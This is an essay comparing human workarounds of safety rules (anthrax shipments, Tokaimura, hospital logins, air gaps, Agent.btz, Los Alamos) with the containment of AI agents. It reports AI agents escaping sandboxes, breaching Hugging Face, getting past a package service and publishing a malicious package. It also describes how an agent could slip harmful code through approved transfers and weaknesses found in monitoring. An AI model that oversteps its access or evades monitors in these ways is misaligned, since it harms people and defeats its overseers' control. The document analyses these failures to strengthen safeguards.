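In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was testing a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria. A scientist in its bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated eight kinds, including anthrax, with chemicals, then moved the extracts to laboratories with less protection. The bacteria were supposed to be dead by then, but the CDC's internal review (2014) described how they might have survived.

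The method came from another CDC laboratory, which had used it successfully on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The scientist treated the bacteria for ten minutes, put samples on plates to see whether anything would grow, and checked after 24 hours. The other laboratory waited 48 hours, but the scientist had understood from a telephone call that 24 were enough. Nothing had grown, and over the next week the extracts went to three lower-containment laboratories.

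The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away after the check, but the steriliser's door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator. Eight days after the scientist prepared the samples, a colleague took out the plates and found anthrax growing on one. The CDC acknowledged that if the door had opened, nobody would have discovered the problem.

The obvious precautions were easy to take. One was to remove the spores from the anthrax extract with a fine filter. The scientist had already filtered half of each extract to see whether filtering affected the results, and anthrax grew only on the unfiltered plate. Using a harmless strain would also have worked. The supervisor asked for dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, but the equipment's manufacturer said the machine couldn't tell strains of the same species apart. Waiting another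 day for growth might not have helped, because chemicals carried over onto the plate could have slowed it.

The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. It then introduced new checks and required the laboratory's head to sign for each shipment, but the rules covered only DNA taken from bacteria. In 2014 the scientist was extracting proteins. The scientist knew that staff always filtered anthrax DNA before sending it out, but assumed that proteins didn't need filtering because the borrowed method left that step out. The CDC put most of the blame on the lack of a written study plan that senior staff had reviewed.

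The CDC first thought about 75 employees might have been exposed (KFF Health News, *CDC Says Scientists May Have Been Exposed To Anthrax*). It later narrowed the group and advised 29 people to continue taking antibiotics (CIDRAP, *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*). No one is known to have fallen ill. The extracts that left high containment had been in the chemicals for 24 hours, much longer than the sample on the plate. When the CDC tested the 24-hour treatment on about 50,000 spores, only four colonies grew.

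The investigation also found a workaround unrelated to the anthrax. Staff often followed a colleague through a secured door without swiping their own cards, which saved each of them a second or two. This made the door records unreliable when the CDC wanted to use them to find out who had been in the affected rooms.

The CDC stopped the laboratory's work with dangerous pathogens and temporarily barred all biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories. It also planned to require written proof that a sample was dead before anyone could move it. The agency knew of four similar incidents in the previous decade. While the CDC was finishing the report, its leaders learned of another, in which one of its laboratories had accidentally shipped a dangerous strain of bird flu earlier that year.

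### What experience was worth

Expertise contributed to these accidents in some ways. Schreiber says he hardly watched the demonstration because he assumed Slotin had done it before and knew how far he could safely go. The workers at Tokaimura had years of experience with uranium that was much less likely to go critical. The CDC scientist relied on colleagues who had succeeded with bacteria that were easier to kill.

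The accidents fit the report's four kinds of skipping to different degrees. Tokaimura is the clearest bypass, but mostly because the company bypassed the regulator. For the workers, the buckets were an authorised exception, and a production engineer had agreed even to the use of the tank. The missing study plan at the CDC looks more like a measure the laboratory had never properly adopted for this kind of work, combined with a misunderstanding about the waiting time. How to classify Slotin's case depends on whether anyone had required the spacers.

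All three accidents involved a shortcut, but it is hard to find anyone who knowingly broke a rule and understood the danger. Slotin comes closest, since he certainly understood the danger. JCO's managers knew the rule, but they and the regulator thought a criticality accident at the plant was impossible, and the plant had no alarm designed to detect one.

### What disaster reports leave out

Investigators start from a disaster and work backwards, so, as with the AI incidents of 2026, nobody counts the shortcuts that ended well. Accident reports alone therefore can't be used to work out how often a laboratory's scientists take shortcuts or how dangerous each shortcut is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists carry out 10,000 hazardous experiments and that five shortcuts lead to disasters. The five reports could be identical whether scientists took shortcuts in 5,000 of the experiments,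 with 1 in 1,000 shortcuts leading to disaster, or in only 50, with 1 in 10 leading to disaster.

The jammed door at the CDC shows that detecting a lapse can depend on luck. If the door had opened, staff would have thrown away the plates on time, and the agency would have recorded a successful experiment and no incident. Other scientists may have moved extracts with just as little proof that they were sterile, and no one noticed because the plates were thrown away on time.

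Hindsight also affects how people judge the decisions. A week after Slotin's accident, Schreiber wrote that Slotin was not negligent by any possible interpretation. Fifty years later, Malenfant reviewed the accident in the format of a modern safety report, found "a cavalier disregard" for all but the most basic safety features, and called the laboratory's management negligent. Schreiber was perhaps too kind, since he was a colleague and, by his own account, shared the responsibility. Malenfant applied standards that had developed partly because of this accident.

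One way to correct for hindsight is to judge people only by what they knew beforehand. Slotin's decision still looks bad by that test, because Daghlian had already died and Fermi had already given his warning. JCO's management also looks bad if it kept the manual from the regulator to avoid a refusal. The CDC scientist looks better, because they hadn't read a 2012 paper that found the chemical method didn't sterilise anthrax, and a supervisor had told them to go ahead.

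Investigators find some human failing in nearly every accident. Reviewers of the 22 known criticality accidents at plants that process nuclear material, the last of which was at Tokaimura, attributed none to equipment failure alone. These findings are less informative than they sound, because people choose, install and maintain the equipment, and anyone who looks hard enough will find a decision to blame.

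Investigators and witnesses have interests too. The NRC agreed that poor regulation had helped cause the Tokaimura accident, then concluded that its own system needed no changes. Schreiber argued strongly against any attempt to establish legal responsibility for Slotin's accident, while Japan opened a criminal investigation and the CDC promised action against individual staff. Fear of punishment may partly explain why it is still unclear who at JCO knew about the tank.

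### When breaking a rule is sensible

One could defend the rule-breaking at Tokaimura by pointing out that the approved procedure was poor. According to Clefs CEA, the approved equipment was too small for the job, so workers had to dissolve several batches in turn, and the batches came out with different concentrations. The buckets apparently did no harm in six years, and even the tank would have been safe if the workers had kept to 2.4 kg.

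Malenfant, who criticized Slotin harshly, also warned against letting rules "become an end in itself". The review recommended guidelines rather than rigid procedures for assembly by hand, because unusual circumstances would require people to depart from such procedures. Reason's example of the British Rail shunters supports the same view, since they couldn't fasten some couplings without breaking the rules.

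People also had to improvise to end the Tokaimura accident. JCO had no procedure for stopping a chain reaction because it had assumed one would never happen. Experts worked out that the water in the tank's cooling jacket was reflecting neutrons back and keeping the reaction going. Workers went in pairs, for two or three minutes at a time, to drain it. When opening a valve released only a little water, they broke the pipe and later forced the rest out with argon gas, which stopped the reaction.

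Unlike the workers who poured uranium into the tank from buckets, these people knew what the danger was. They had modelled the reaction and measured the radiation, and they limited how long each pair was exposed. The workers were trying to solve a real problem with their equipment, but they didn't know what the column was for. Its shape and the mass limit protected against the same accident, so the workers could have safely given up either one alone, but they gave up both.

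People who do a job every day are often the best judges of whether a rule gets in the way, but they may not know what the rule prevents or, as in Rasmussen's account of drift, which other protections their colleagues have already removed. This is probably the main weakness in the case for sensible rule-breaking.

Asking someone who does know would solve much of this, as long as that person can refuse. JCO seems to have avoided asking its regulator because the regulator could refuse. The regulator might have rejected the buckets, but it might also have approved a larger column with a safe shape, which would have fixed most of what the workers disliked about the old equipment.

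## Workarounds in computer security and isolated networks

Like the workers at Tokaimura, office workers often have to follow rules that nobody has explained to them, though much less is at stake. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied why people write down and share passwords they are supposed to keep secret. They collected 139 answers to an online questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm.

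Half the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The true share may be much higher, because the other half left the question blank and nobody answered no. One employee blamed the requirement to choose a new password every month. Others kept the same word and changed the number at the end, then lost track of which number they had reached.

Adams and Sasse blamed the design of the rules more than carelessness. Their best evidence is that staff at the two companies objected to opposite rules. The technology company gave people individual passwords for work they did in teams, and staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm had group passwords even for personal information such as email, and staff insisted on individual ones. People who didn't care about security would have had no reason to object to a group password.

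The technology company wanted individual passwords partly so that it could trace who had done what, but most users had never thought of this. The only one who had was using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that those colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. Security departments told users as little as possible because they believed secrecy makes a system harder to attack, so users had to guess what the threats were. One thought a wife's maiden name was a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it.

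Adams and Sasse relied on self-reports, and people who break a rule have a reason to blame it. But most users did take care when they could see a threat. Adams and Sasse also found that getting around one security measure lowered users' respect for the others. The compliance budget predicts a similar result because people run out of effort, but these users had also stopped believing that the rules made sense.

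### Hospital logins

Hospital staff often have a better excuse, because a patient may be waiting. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed some of them, and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They saw entire units share a password taped to a medical device. Staff had written the code for a locked emergency supply room on its door so nobody would have to remember it in a crisis.

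Automatic log-off caused particular trouble. One hospital used sensors to end a session when the user walked away, and staff defeated them with polystyrene cups. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. One doctor's dictation system logged out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. The doctor estimated that these logins took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

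Koppel and colleagues blame system designers for not looking closely enough at how clinicians work. One of their examples is hard to blame on carelessness. One hospital's system blocked nurses from logging in if they were still logged in elsewhere. A nurse who discovered this after dressing for surgery had to take off the sterile gown or shout for a colleague to end the other session.

But the rules also protected patients. Doctors have ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds "the norm, rather than the exception", but they collected examples rather than counting how often staff followed the rules. Their examples show why a count based on computer records could mislead: a shared login looks the same in the log as a proper one.

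Delays in AI research rarely put lives at risk, but much of what the clinicians were trying to avoid was also just inconvenience. The doctor resented the repeated logins even though dictating notes is routine work. The credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared resembles the password taped to the device.

### Air gaps that were not there

Industrial networks that are meant to be isolated often turn out to have outside connections, even though an air gap should be harder to work around than a password because it leaves no connection to misuse. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that in hundreds of security assessments at private companies, assessors had never found a control network, which operates a company's machinery, that was separate from the office network. On average they found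 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

These companies may not have been typical, and the count is 15 years old. McGurk didn't say how many of them had believed their control networks were isolated, or who had made the connections. Different people probably added the 11 connections for sensible reasons, such as a supplier's remote support or a feed of production figures for managers, without a list of the others. That seems more likely than one engineer bypassing a rule.

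The engineer Eric Byres called protection by air gaps the leading myth in industrial security. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) replied that true air gaps survive in the most sensitive control systems, and that one-way gateways, which let readings leave a plant but let nothing back in, give other systems the most important benefits of isolation. The author worked for a company that sells these gateways, but could still be right about the most sensitive systems, which McGurk may not have been describing.

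Even a truly isolated plant has to exchange data with the outside world. Its computers need security fixes, suppliers send corrected control programs, and managers want to know how much the plant is producing. Without a network connection, somebody has to carry the files on a laptop or a USB drive. A USB drive is cheap, works with nearly every computer and doesn't require help from the network team. But it gets plugged into computers both inside and outside the isolated network, so malicious software that copies itself onto drives can spread between them. A company can filter and log the traffic on a network connection, but it is much harder to keep track of USB drives.

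### The infected drives of 2008

In October 2008, National Security Agency analysts detected a program called Agent.btz trying to contact an outside computer from inside a classified US military network that was separate from the public internet. The program had spread by copying itself between thumb drives and computers. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later called this the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Lynn (2010) wrote in *Defending a New Domain* that it began when someone put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East.

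Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post report based on interviews with two dozen officials and others, gives one likely explanation. Someone in Afghanistan, where the most infections occurred, may have used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer.

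In a Pentagon news report, Lynn said that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one (Garamone, 2010). That person may have been trying to get ordinary work done, since officers in the field relied on drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The Pentagon didn't ban the drives until November 2008, so much of this was probably accepted practice, even if using the same drive in an internet café was not.

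The ban was the most controversial order of the response, and officers in the field objected to it. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that it lasted until February 2010 and that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. It is hard to be confident that a network is isolated without knowing which computers are on it.

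Lynn said a foreign intelligence agency had put the program on the drive. Some people who worked on the clean-up doubted this, partly because the program was unsophisticated. It was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk, and administrators could have stopped it from spreading by turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs on a drive. If the doubters are right, the military's own habits let a fairly crude program into its secret networks, even though no one had aimed it at them.

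The isolation still helped, because Agent.btz needed instructions from outside before it could steal anything, and the secret networks had very few links to the internet. Officials found no evidence that it had reached its controllers or that secret documents had leaked.

### Two missing disks at Los Alamos

Organisations can also respond too strongly to a warning. On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory where Slotin had died, found that two classified computer disks were missing from its inventory. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. On 16 July the director stopped all work except activities the laboratory designated as critical, and work didn't fully return to normal until May 2005.

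GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, reported in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) that the laboratory had set up inventory numbers for the missing disks but nobody had created them, and that employees later falsified records to hide the error. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory's director said that two people had signed an inventory sheet without doing the inventory. The laboratory fired both of them. If they had not signed, it might have quickly discovered that the disks did not exist.

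The shutdown therefore resulted partly from a workaround. Signing the sheet satisfied the rule only formally, like approving a permission prompt without reading it, and probably saved the two employees very little time. The table gives the official estimates of what followed.

| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $121 million | Staff time and other direct costs of the stopped work |
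| Los Alamos, with full support costs | About $155 million | The same, plus administration that supported the stopped work |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | $370 million | An upper limit that counts each unit as fully stopped until all its work resumed |
| Other Energy Department sites | $13.2 million | A separate halt to work with classified disks and drives |

GAO thought neither of the two main estimates of the Los Alamos shutdown's cost, $121 million and $370 million, was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how many hours staff spent on the shutdown.

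The laboratory stopped work partly because of the disks and partly because reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had risen from 81 in the 2002 fiscal year to 98 in the year to June 2004. Staff used the shutdown to look for problems and found almost 3,500, including 430 that they had to fix before restarting. Nearly all the delayed programmes had caught up by the end of the 2005 fiscal year. But 341 of the 384 activities reviewed were low-risk, such as administration and unclassified computer work, and stopping them did little to help the search for the disks.

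The rest of the Energy Department responded more proportionately. Its other sites stopped only their work with classified disks and drives, checked that none were missing, and almost all resumed within six weeks. A manager should stop work if the chance that an alarm is real, multiplied by the harm that stopping would prevent, is greater than the harm that stopping would cause. A narrower halt that would prevent the same harm but cause only a tenth as much is worth ordering even when the alarm is a tenth as likely to be real. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a much narrower decision in June 2026 than the director of Los Alamos, since they could have stopped one evaluation.

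Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that staff knew the rules but had long considered many of the precautions too cumbersome and not really necessary. The shutdown didn't fully change this. In June 2005 an employee who inhaled acid fumes and went to hospital didn't tell managers for seven weeks. The laboratory also cut its classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 20,000 by March 2005, and kept them in 20 central libraries. Even so, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

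### What keeps staff on classified networks in line

Most people who use classified networks may follow the rules most of the time. Lynn estimated that the US military's system had 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices in 2010, and we can learn little from well-known breaches about what the other users were doing. Agent.btz reached hundreds of thousands of computers, but one drive could infect many of them without anyone else breaking a rule.

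These users also have a lot to lose. The government investigates them before granting a clearance, and losing it can end a career. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a researcher saved 80 hours a year by skipping a safeguard. If getting caught means losing the equivalent of ten years' work, or 18,000 hours, then skipping the safeguard loses more time than it saves, on average, once the yearly chance of getting caught exceeds about one in 225.

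Day-to-day enforcement is much milder than this. In October 2011, according to F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011), first-time offenders who connected an unauthorised USB device had to retake an online security course within seven days. For a second offence, the base told their commander, disabled their account for 14 days and trained them individually. The base had also begun to receive the user's name, the computer and the time for each device, so offenders were likely to be caught. But almost three years after the original ban, many people were still connecting devices without permission, though the base didn't say how many.

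Criminal penalties mainly threaten people who steal or leak secrets, and they don't always deter even those people. The measures that followed Agent.btz didn't prevent a huge leak of classified files to WikiLeaks, which the government blamed on an Army intelligence analyst. Harsh penalties can also give people a reason to hide small mistakes. The two employees at Los Alamos may have had this in mind, though their motive isn't clear.

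Staff can also bypass a secure network by using another service. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, "did not comply" with policy when he sent sensitive operational information over Signal, a commercial messaging app (McBrien, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth’s Signal Use*, 2025). The same office reviewed its earlier findings on unapproved messaging in *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) and recommended giving staff approved tools that meet their needs and have a "user-friendly interface". Adams and Sasse had made much the same argument about passwords 26 years earlier.

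An AI company has only some of these means of control. It can check job applicants' backgrounds, log what employees do and fire them, but it can't punish them by revoking a government clearance, because their jobs don't require one. A researcher fired for skipping containment may soon find work at another company. Outside inspection is mostly voluntary. An employee could probably be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets if they sold model weights, but probably not for opening a network connection to finish a run.

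The government reimbursed the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos laboratory, for nearly all the costs of the shutdown there, and disputed only $14.3 million. An AI company that stopped work for ten months would have to pay its staff and computing bills itself while its competitors carried on.

### An intruder that starts on the inside

Security clearances and prison sentences deter people, but there is no reason to think they would deter a contained AI. Isolation is also less reliable against an AI agent than it was against Agent.btz, which was nearly harmless without instructions from outside. An AI agent can look for security flaws and write its own programs while cut off, so it may need only a brief connection. OpenAI's agents took less than a day to get past the company's rebuilt package service.

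A plant's one-way gateway keeps outsiders from sending anything in, but an AI developer is more worried about what the AI might send out. Reversing the gateway would let packages and data in but block everything going out, including the results that researchers need. Somebody therefore has to carry the AI's work across the gap, and some of it may be code that people will run on connected computers. The AI would not need to trick an employee into carrying a malicious file, as an outside attacker does, because its developers take its files out as part of their job. A ban on unauthorised drives would not stop a harmful program in an approved transfer.

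In other respects a developer has a much easier task than the Pentagon had in 2008. It knows which computers the model should be running on, and it can pause the model, record everything it writes and repeat a suspicious run under closer watch. According to Garamone, Lynn estimated that basic security measures and defences at the edge of a network stop about 80 per cent of threats, and he wanted tools to find the rest inside the network, which is roughly the job of a developer's monitors.

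## Measures that have reduced skipping

No frontier developer has published figures on how often its staff skipped containment measures before and after a rule change. The evidence on remedies therefore comes mostly from users of programming agents, and from hospitals, roads and submarines, where people have measured results for much longer.

### Making the safeguard less work

If people skip safeguards because they take too much effort, making them easier to use should help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. Anthropic doesn't say how long it measured this, or whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

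Somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, whereas auto mode needs less attention. Its automated reviewer runs a quick check on each action, and a longer one only on actions that the quick check flags. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, but the full process blocked only 0.4 per cent. If an agent takes 500 harmless actions a day, the full process reduces false alarms from about 42 to two. The agent usually finds another way to do a blocked task, so even those two rarely need a person. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

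Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25 per cent more code changes. It describes no control group, and teams that adopt a new feature early may have been speeding up anyway. But if even part of the gain is real, engineers have a selfish reason to leave auto mode on, which is unusual for a safeguard. Gusto, one of the customers, adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks entirely. About one in ten of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a blocked action. Anthropic doesn't say how many of Gusto's engineers had switched the checks off before, or how many do now.

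Reducing friction can also reduce control. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, auto mode missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". That person also no longer follows what the agent is doing as it works.

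But few people were reading the prompts. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people let through 86 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11 per cent. At those rates, auto mode would let through more dangerous actions than people did only if agents attempted about eight times as many.

That margin could shrink as companies give agents more to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Rasmussen expected people to use up extra safety margin in this way. The reply therefore seems convincing for ordinary programming, but weaker for an unreleased model, where a single miss could do great harm and a developer could spare someone to read carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes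 changes.

Auto mode became the default only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether users will keep it on or go back to switching off the checks.

### Taking the choice away

A default applies to everyone who never changes it, and an employer can go further by fixing the setting for everybody. Garner Health, another Anthropic customer, used central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Auto mode also suspends any standing rule that would let the agent run almost any command, so a rule that a user set for convenience months earlier can't bypass the check. The rule applies again as soon as the user changes mode.

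Physical interlocks have a longer record. An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting if the driver fails a breath test. In 2011 Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of drivers convicted of drink-driving, and found that those with interlocks were typically rearrested about 67 per cent less often than those without. After the devices were removed, the drivers reoffended about as often as those who had never had one.

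People may also refuse to put up with an interlock. For the 1974 model year, American regulators required that many new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers complained so much that Congress outlawed the requirement in October 1974. Researchers might react similarly if an AI developer blocked every download, and they would be complaining to managers with release dates to meet.

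OpenAI removed some choices from its researchers after July 2026. Previously, the restrictions on a model's environment varied with the dataset and the task. The company now sets requirements for whole classes of work:

- High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network control.
- Technical controls prevent this work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, which is how the agents got out in July.
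- OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- For its Astra models, it monitors all use with tools.

Under these rules, hacking tests are monitored by default, and anyone who leaves monitoring off to save time is breaking a rule. The rules would have covered the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI can still allow other research workloads to fetch live web pages case by case. Containment could gradually weaken again through these exceptions, since each approval is likely to look reasonable on its own.

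OpenAI hasn't published compliance figures, and the early results are mixed. The escape of 20 September came less than a month after the company set out the rules in its incident report, while it was still moving work to the new environments. A configuration error apparently caused it. A rule for a whole class of work can prevent an engineer from choosing to skip a safeguard, but it can't prevent mistakes in setting the safeguard up.

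Requiring monitoring also does little good if the monitor is weak. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities.

Strict isolation brings its own problems. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, and customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic later moved the part that directs the agent outside the machine, while keeping the code it runs inside, and judged that this reduced security only slightly, which may well be right. Designers loosen barriers for the same reasons users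 do, but they have more time to consider the decision.

### Giving someone authority to stop

OpenAI's new rule gives responders 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag the activity, so a run could continue for about an hour. That is much faster than the company's response in the summer, but Claude's malicious package on PyPI showed that serious harm can happen in that time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, which would help when the person on call is asleep or reluctant to decide.

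Other industries often give this authority to more people. A 2013 US rule for offshore oil and gas requires operators to let everyone on a facility stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and only the person with ultimate authority on the facility can allow work to resume. OpenAI's 30-minute expectation applies to the teams that are paged. The company also plans to introduce a procedure for concerns that employees raise themselves, and clearer rules about who may approve a restart. In May, training continued after one team noticed forbidden internet access. A right to stop the run or a duty to report the access might have changed what happened next.

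A right to stop work is useful only if people exercise it, and a junior employee may not want to halt a senior colleague's project. Some of the best evidence that such a right can work comes from an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors inserting a catheter into a large vein had to follow a short checklist, and nurses had authority to stop them if they skipped a step. The hospital also put the necessary supplies on one cart. Bloodstream infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to none in the last quarter of 2002.

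More than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, then adopted a similar programme. Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter days within 18 months, and a later study found that the improvement had lasted three years. Neither programme shows how much the nurses' authority contributed, because the hospitals changed several things at once. Infections may also have been falling anyway. The evaluators of a comparable English programme thought that much of its success was part of a wider national improvement.

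### Hand hygiene campaigns

Hospitals have tried several of these remedies on hand-cleaning and measured the results. The table shows three campaigns.

| Campaign | Before | After | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva's university hospitals | 48% | 66% | Three years |
| World Health Organization programme, 43 hospitals in five countries | 51% | 67% | Hospitals continued the work for at least two years |
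| One New York intensive care unit, with cameras and feedback | Under 10% | 82%, later 88% | About 21 months |

Geneva's hospitals mainly made hand cleaning easier. From the mid-1990s they put alcohol rub beside beds and gave staff pocket bottles, so nobody had to walk to a sink. They also put up posters and gave staff feedback on their performance. Pittet and colleagues, who reported the results in 2000, used observers whom staff knew about, which probably inflated both compliance figures. But hand rub use per patient had more than quadrupled by 1998, which supports a real improvement. The share of patients with a hospital infection fell from about 17 to 10 per cent. Nurses improved, but doctors' compliance remained poor even though the rule had become easier to follow.

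The New York unit pointed cameras at its sinks and dispensers, and auditors outside the hospital watched the video. For the first 16 weeks the staff got no feedback and cleaned their hands less than 10 per cent of the time. Then the hospital began displaying the results on the unit in near real time, and compliance rose to 82 per cent. The cameras were there throughout, so most of the increase probably came from the feedback. An AI company that logs every sandbox exception but doesn't show teams their own totals may be missing most of the benefit of logging.

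Some of these gains disappear when the monitoring ends. Staats and colleagues (2017) studied electronic monitoring of hand hygiene in 71 units at 42 hospitals. Compliance rose sharply at first and later began to decline. Where hospitals stopped monitoring, it eventually fell below its original level. Staff may have come to see cleaning their hands as something they did for the monitor. A developer that tightens oversight after an accident and relaxes it once attention fades risks a similar result.

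### Inspectors and reporters from outside

The US Navy has kept up a strict programme for much longer. In April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints beforehand, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were below standard, which suggested more than 400 bad joints, but the Navy carried on.

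The Navy's response, called SUBSAFE, covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after flooding. For those parts, the Navy requires written evidence that the design, material and workmanship meet the standard. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a technical requirement unless independent engineers agree, and a separate safety office audits the work.

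Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement.

A review in the mid-1980s found that even in this programme, success had made people complacent and they had begun to treat requirements as goals, so the Navy strengthened its audits. Written evidence can also be false. US prosecutors found that a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma had falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 steel castings, many of them for submarine hulls, over about three decades until 2017. Auditors had been reading her paperwork for years. She told investigators that she thought one of the required test temperatures was unreasonable.

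Inspection has also missed serious lapses in biology. GAO reported that a US Army laboratory in Utah accidentally sent live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015, even though federal inspectors oversaw laboratories that handled anthrax. A private company discovered the problem when it tested a sample. Inspectors may raise general standards, as the British and American risk assessment forms suggested, but they can check only a small part of the work. An AI developer could run a similar test by having an outsider try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

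Aviation relies more on self-reporting. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier, but that airline's warning to its own pilots hadn't reached other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses on behalf of the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

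Pilots, controllers and others have filed about two million reports with aviation's safety reporting system. These don't show how much rule-breaking has fallen, because a rise in reports may mean more violations or more honesty. The system is useful mainly because it records shortcuts that caused no harm, which accident investigators never see. AI researchers have no comparable place to report that they broke containment rules by opening a network connection for an afternoon.

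### Proposals for outside checks on AI

In September 2026 the United States had no federal law on which AI incidents a company must report or who should investigate them, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database that would let companies learn from each other's failures. Such a database could spread warnings like Anthropic's about its contractor's open connection, but the benefit would depend on whether companies also reported near misses.

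METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

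Most of METR's questions concern why the model misbehaved, so investigators would need to ask separately why people let it continue. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the agents' activity between 7 and 13 July, which left out the 27 June decision not to stop the run. METR and Redwood also couldn't run the model that had done most of the damage. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what the investigators could see.

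Investigators who need a company's permission can't force it to answer questions. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI therefore want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. The body would investigate only incidents that meet clear criteria and would protect some confidential information. Companies might still respond by keeping fewer records. In July a bipartisan group in the House proposed regular security audits by government-accredited auditors, according to Reuters (2026). An advantage of audits is that they can take place before a disaster.

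*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which predates the incidents, draws on a workshop of 20 experts to recommend safeguards for when AI agents do most of a company's research. It recommends that developers understand how they train and test their systems, detect agents that misuse computing power, quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft by people or by AI. Developers should also have a plan to restrict suspicious agents and, if necessary, shut them down. According to the paper, most of these practices take more than two years to prepare.

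Clymer and colleagues also suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff to learn about risks inside companies. They could ask, in confidence, how often people had switched off a sandbox or carried on after an alarm. Staff would probably underreport this, as scientists seem to underreport working without lab coats. But if governments repeated the questions every year, they could at least see whether skipping fell after a new rule was introduced.
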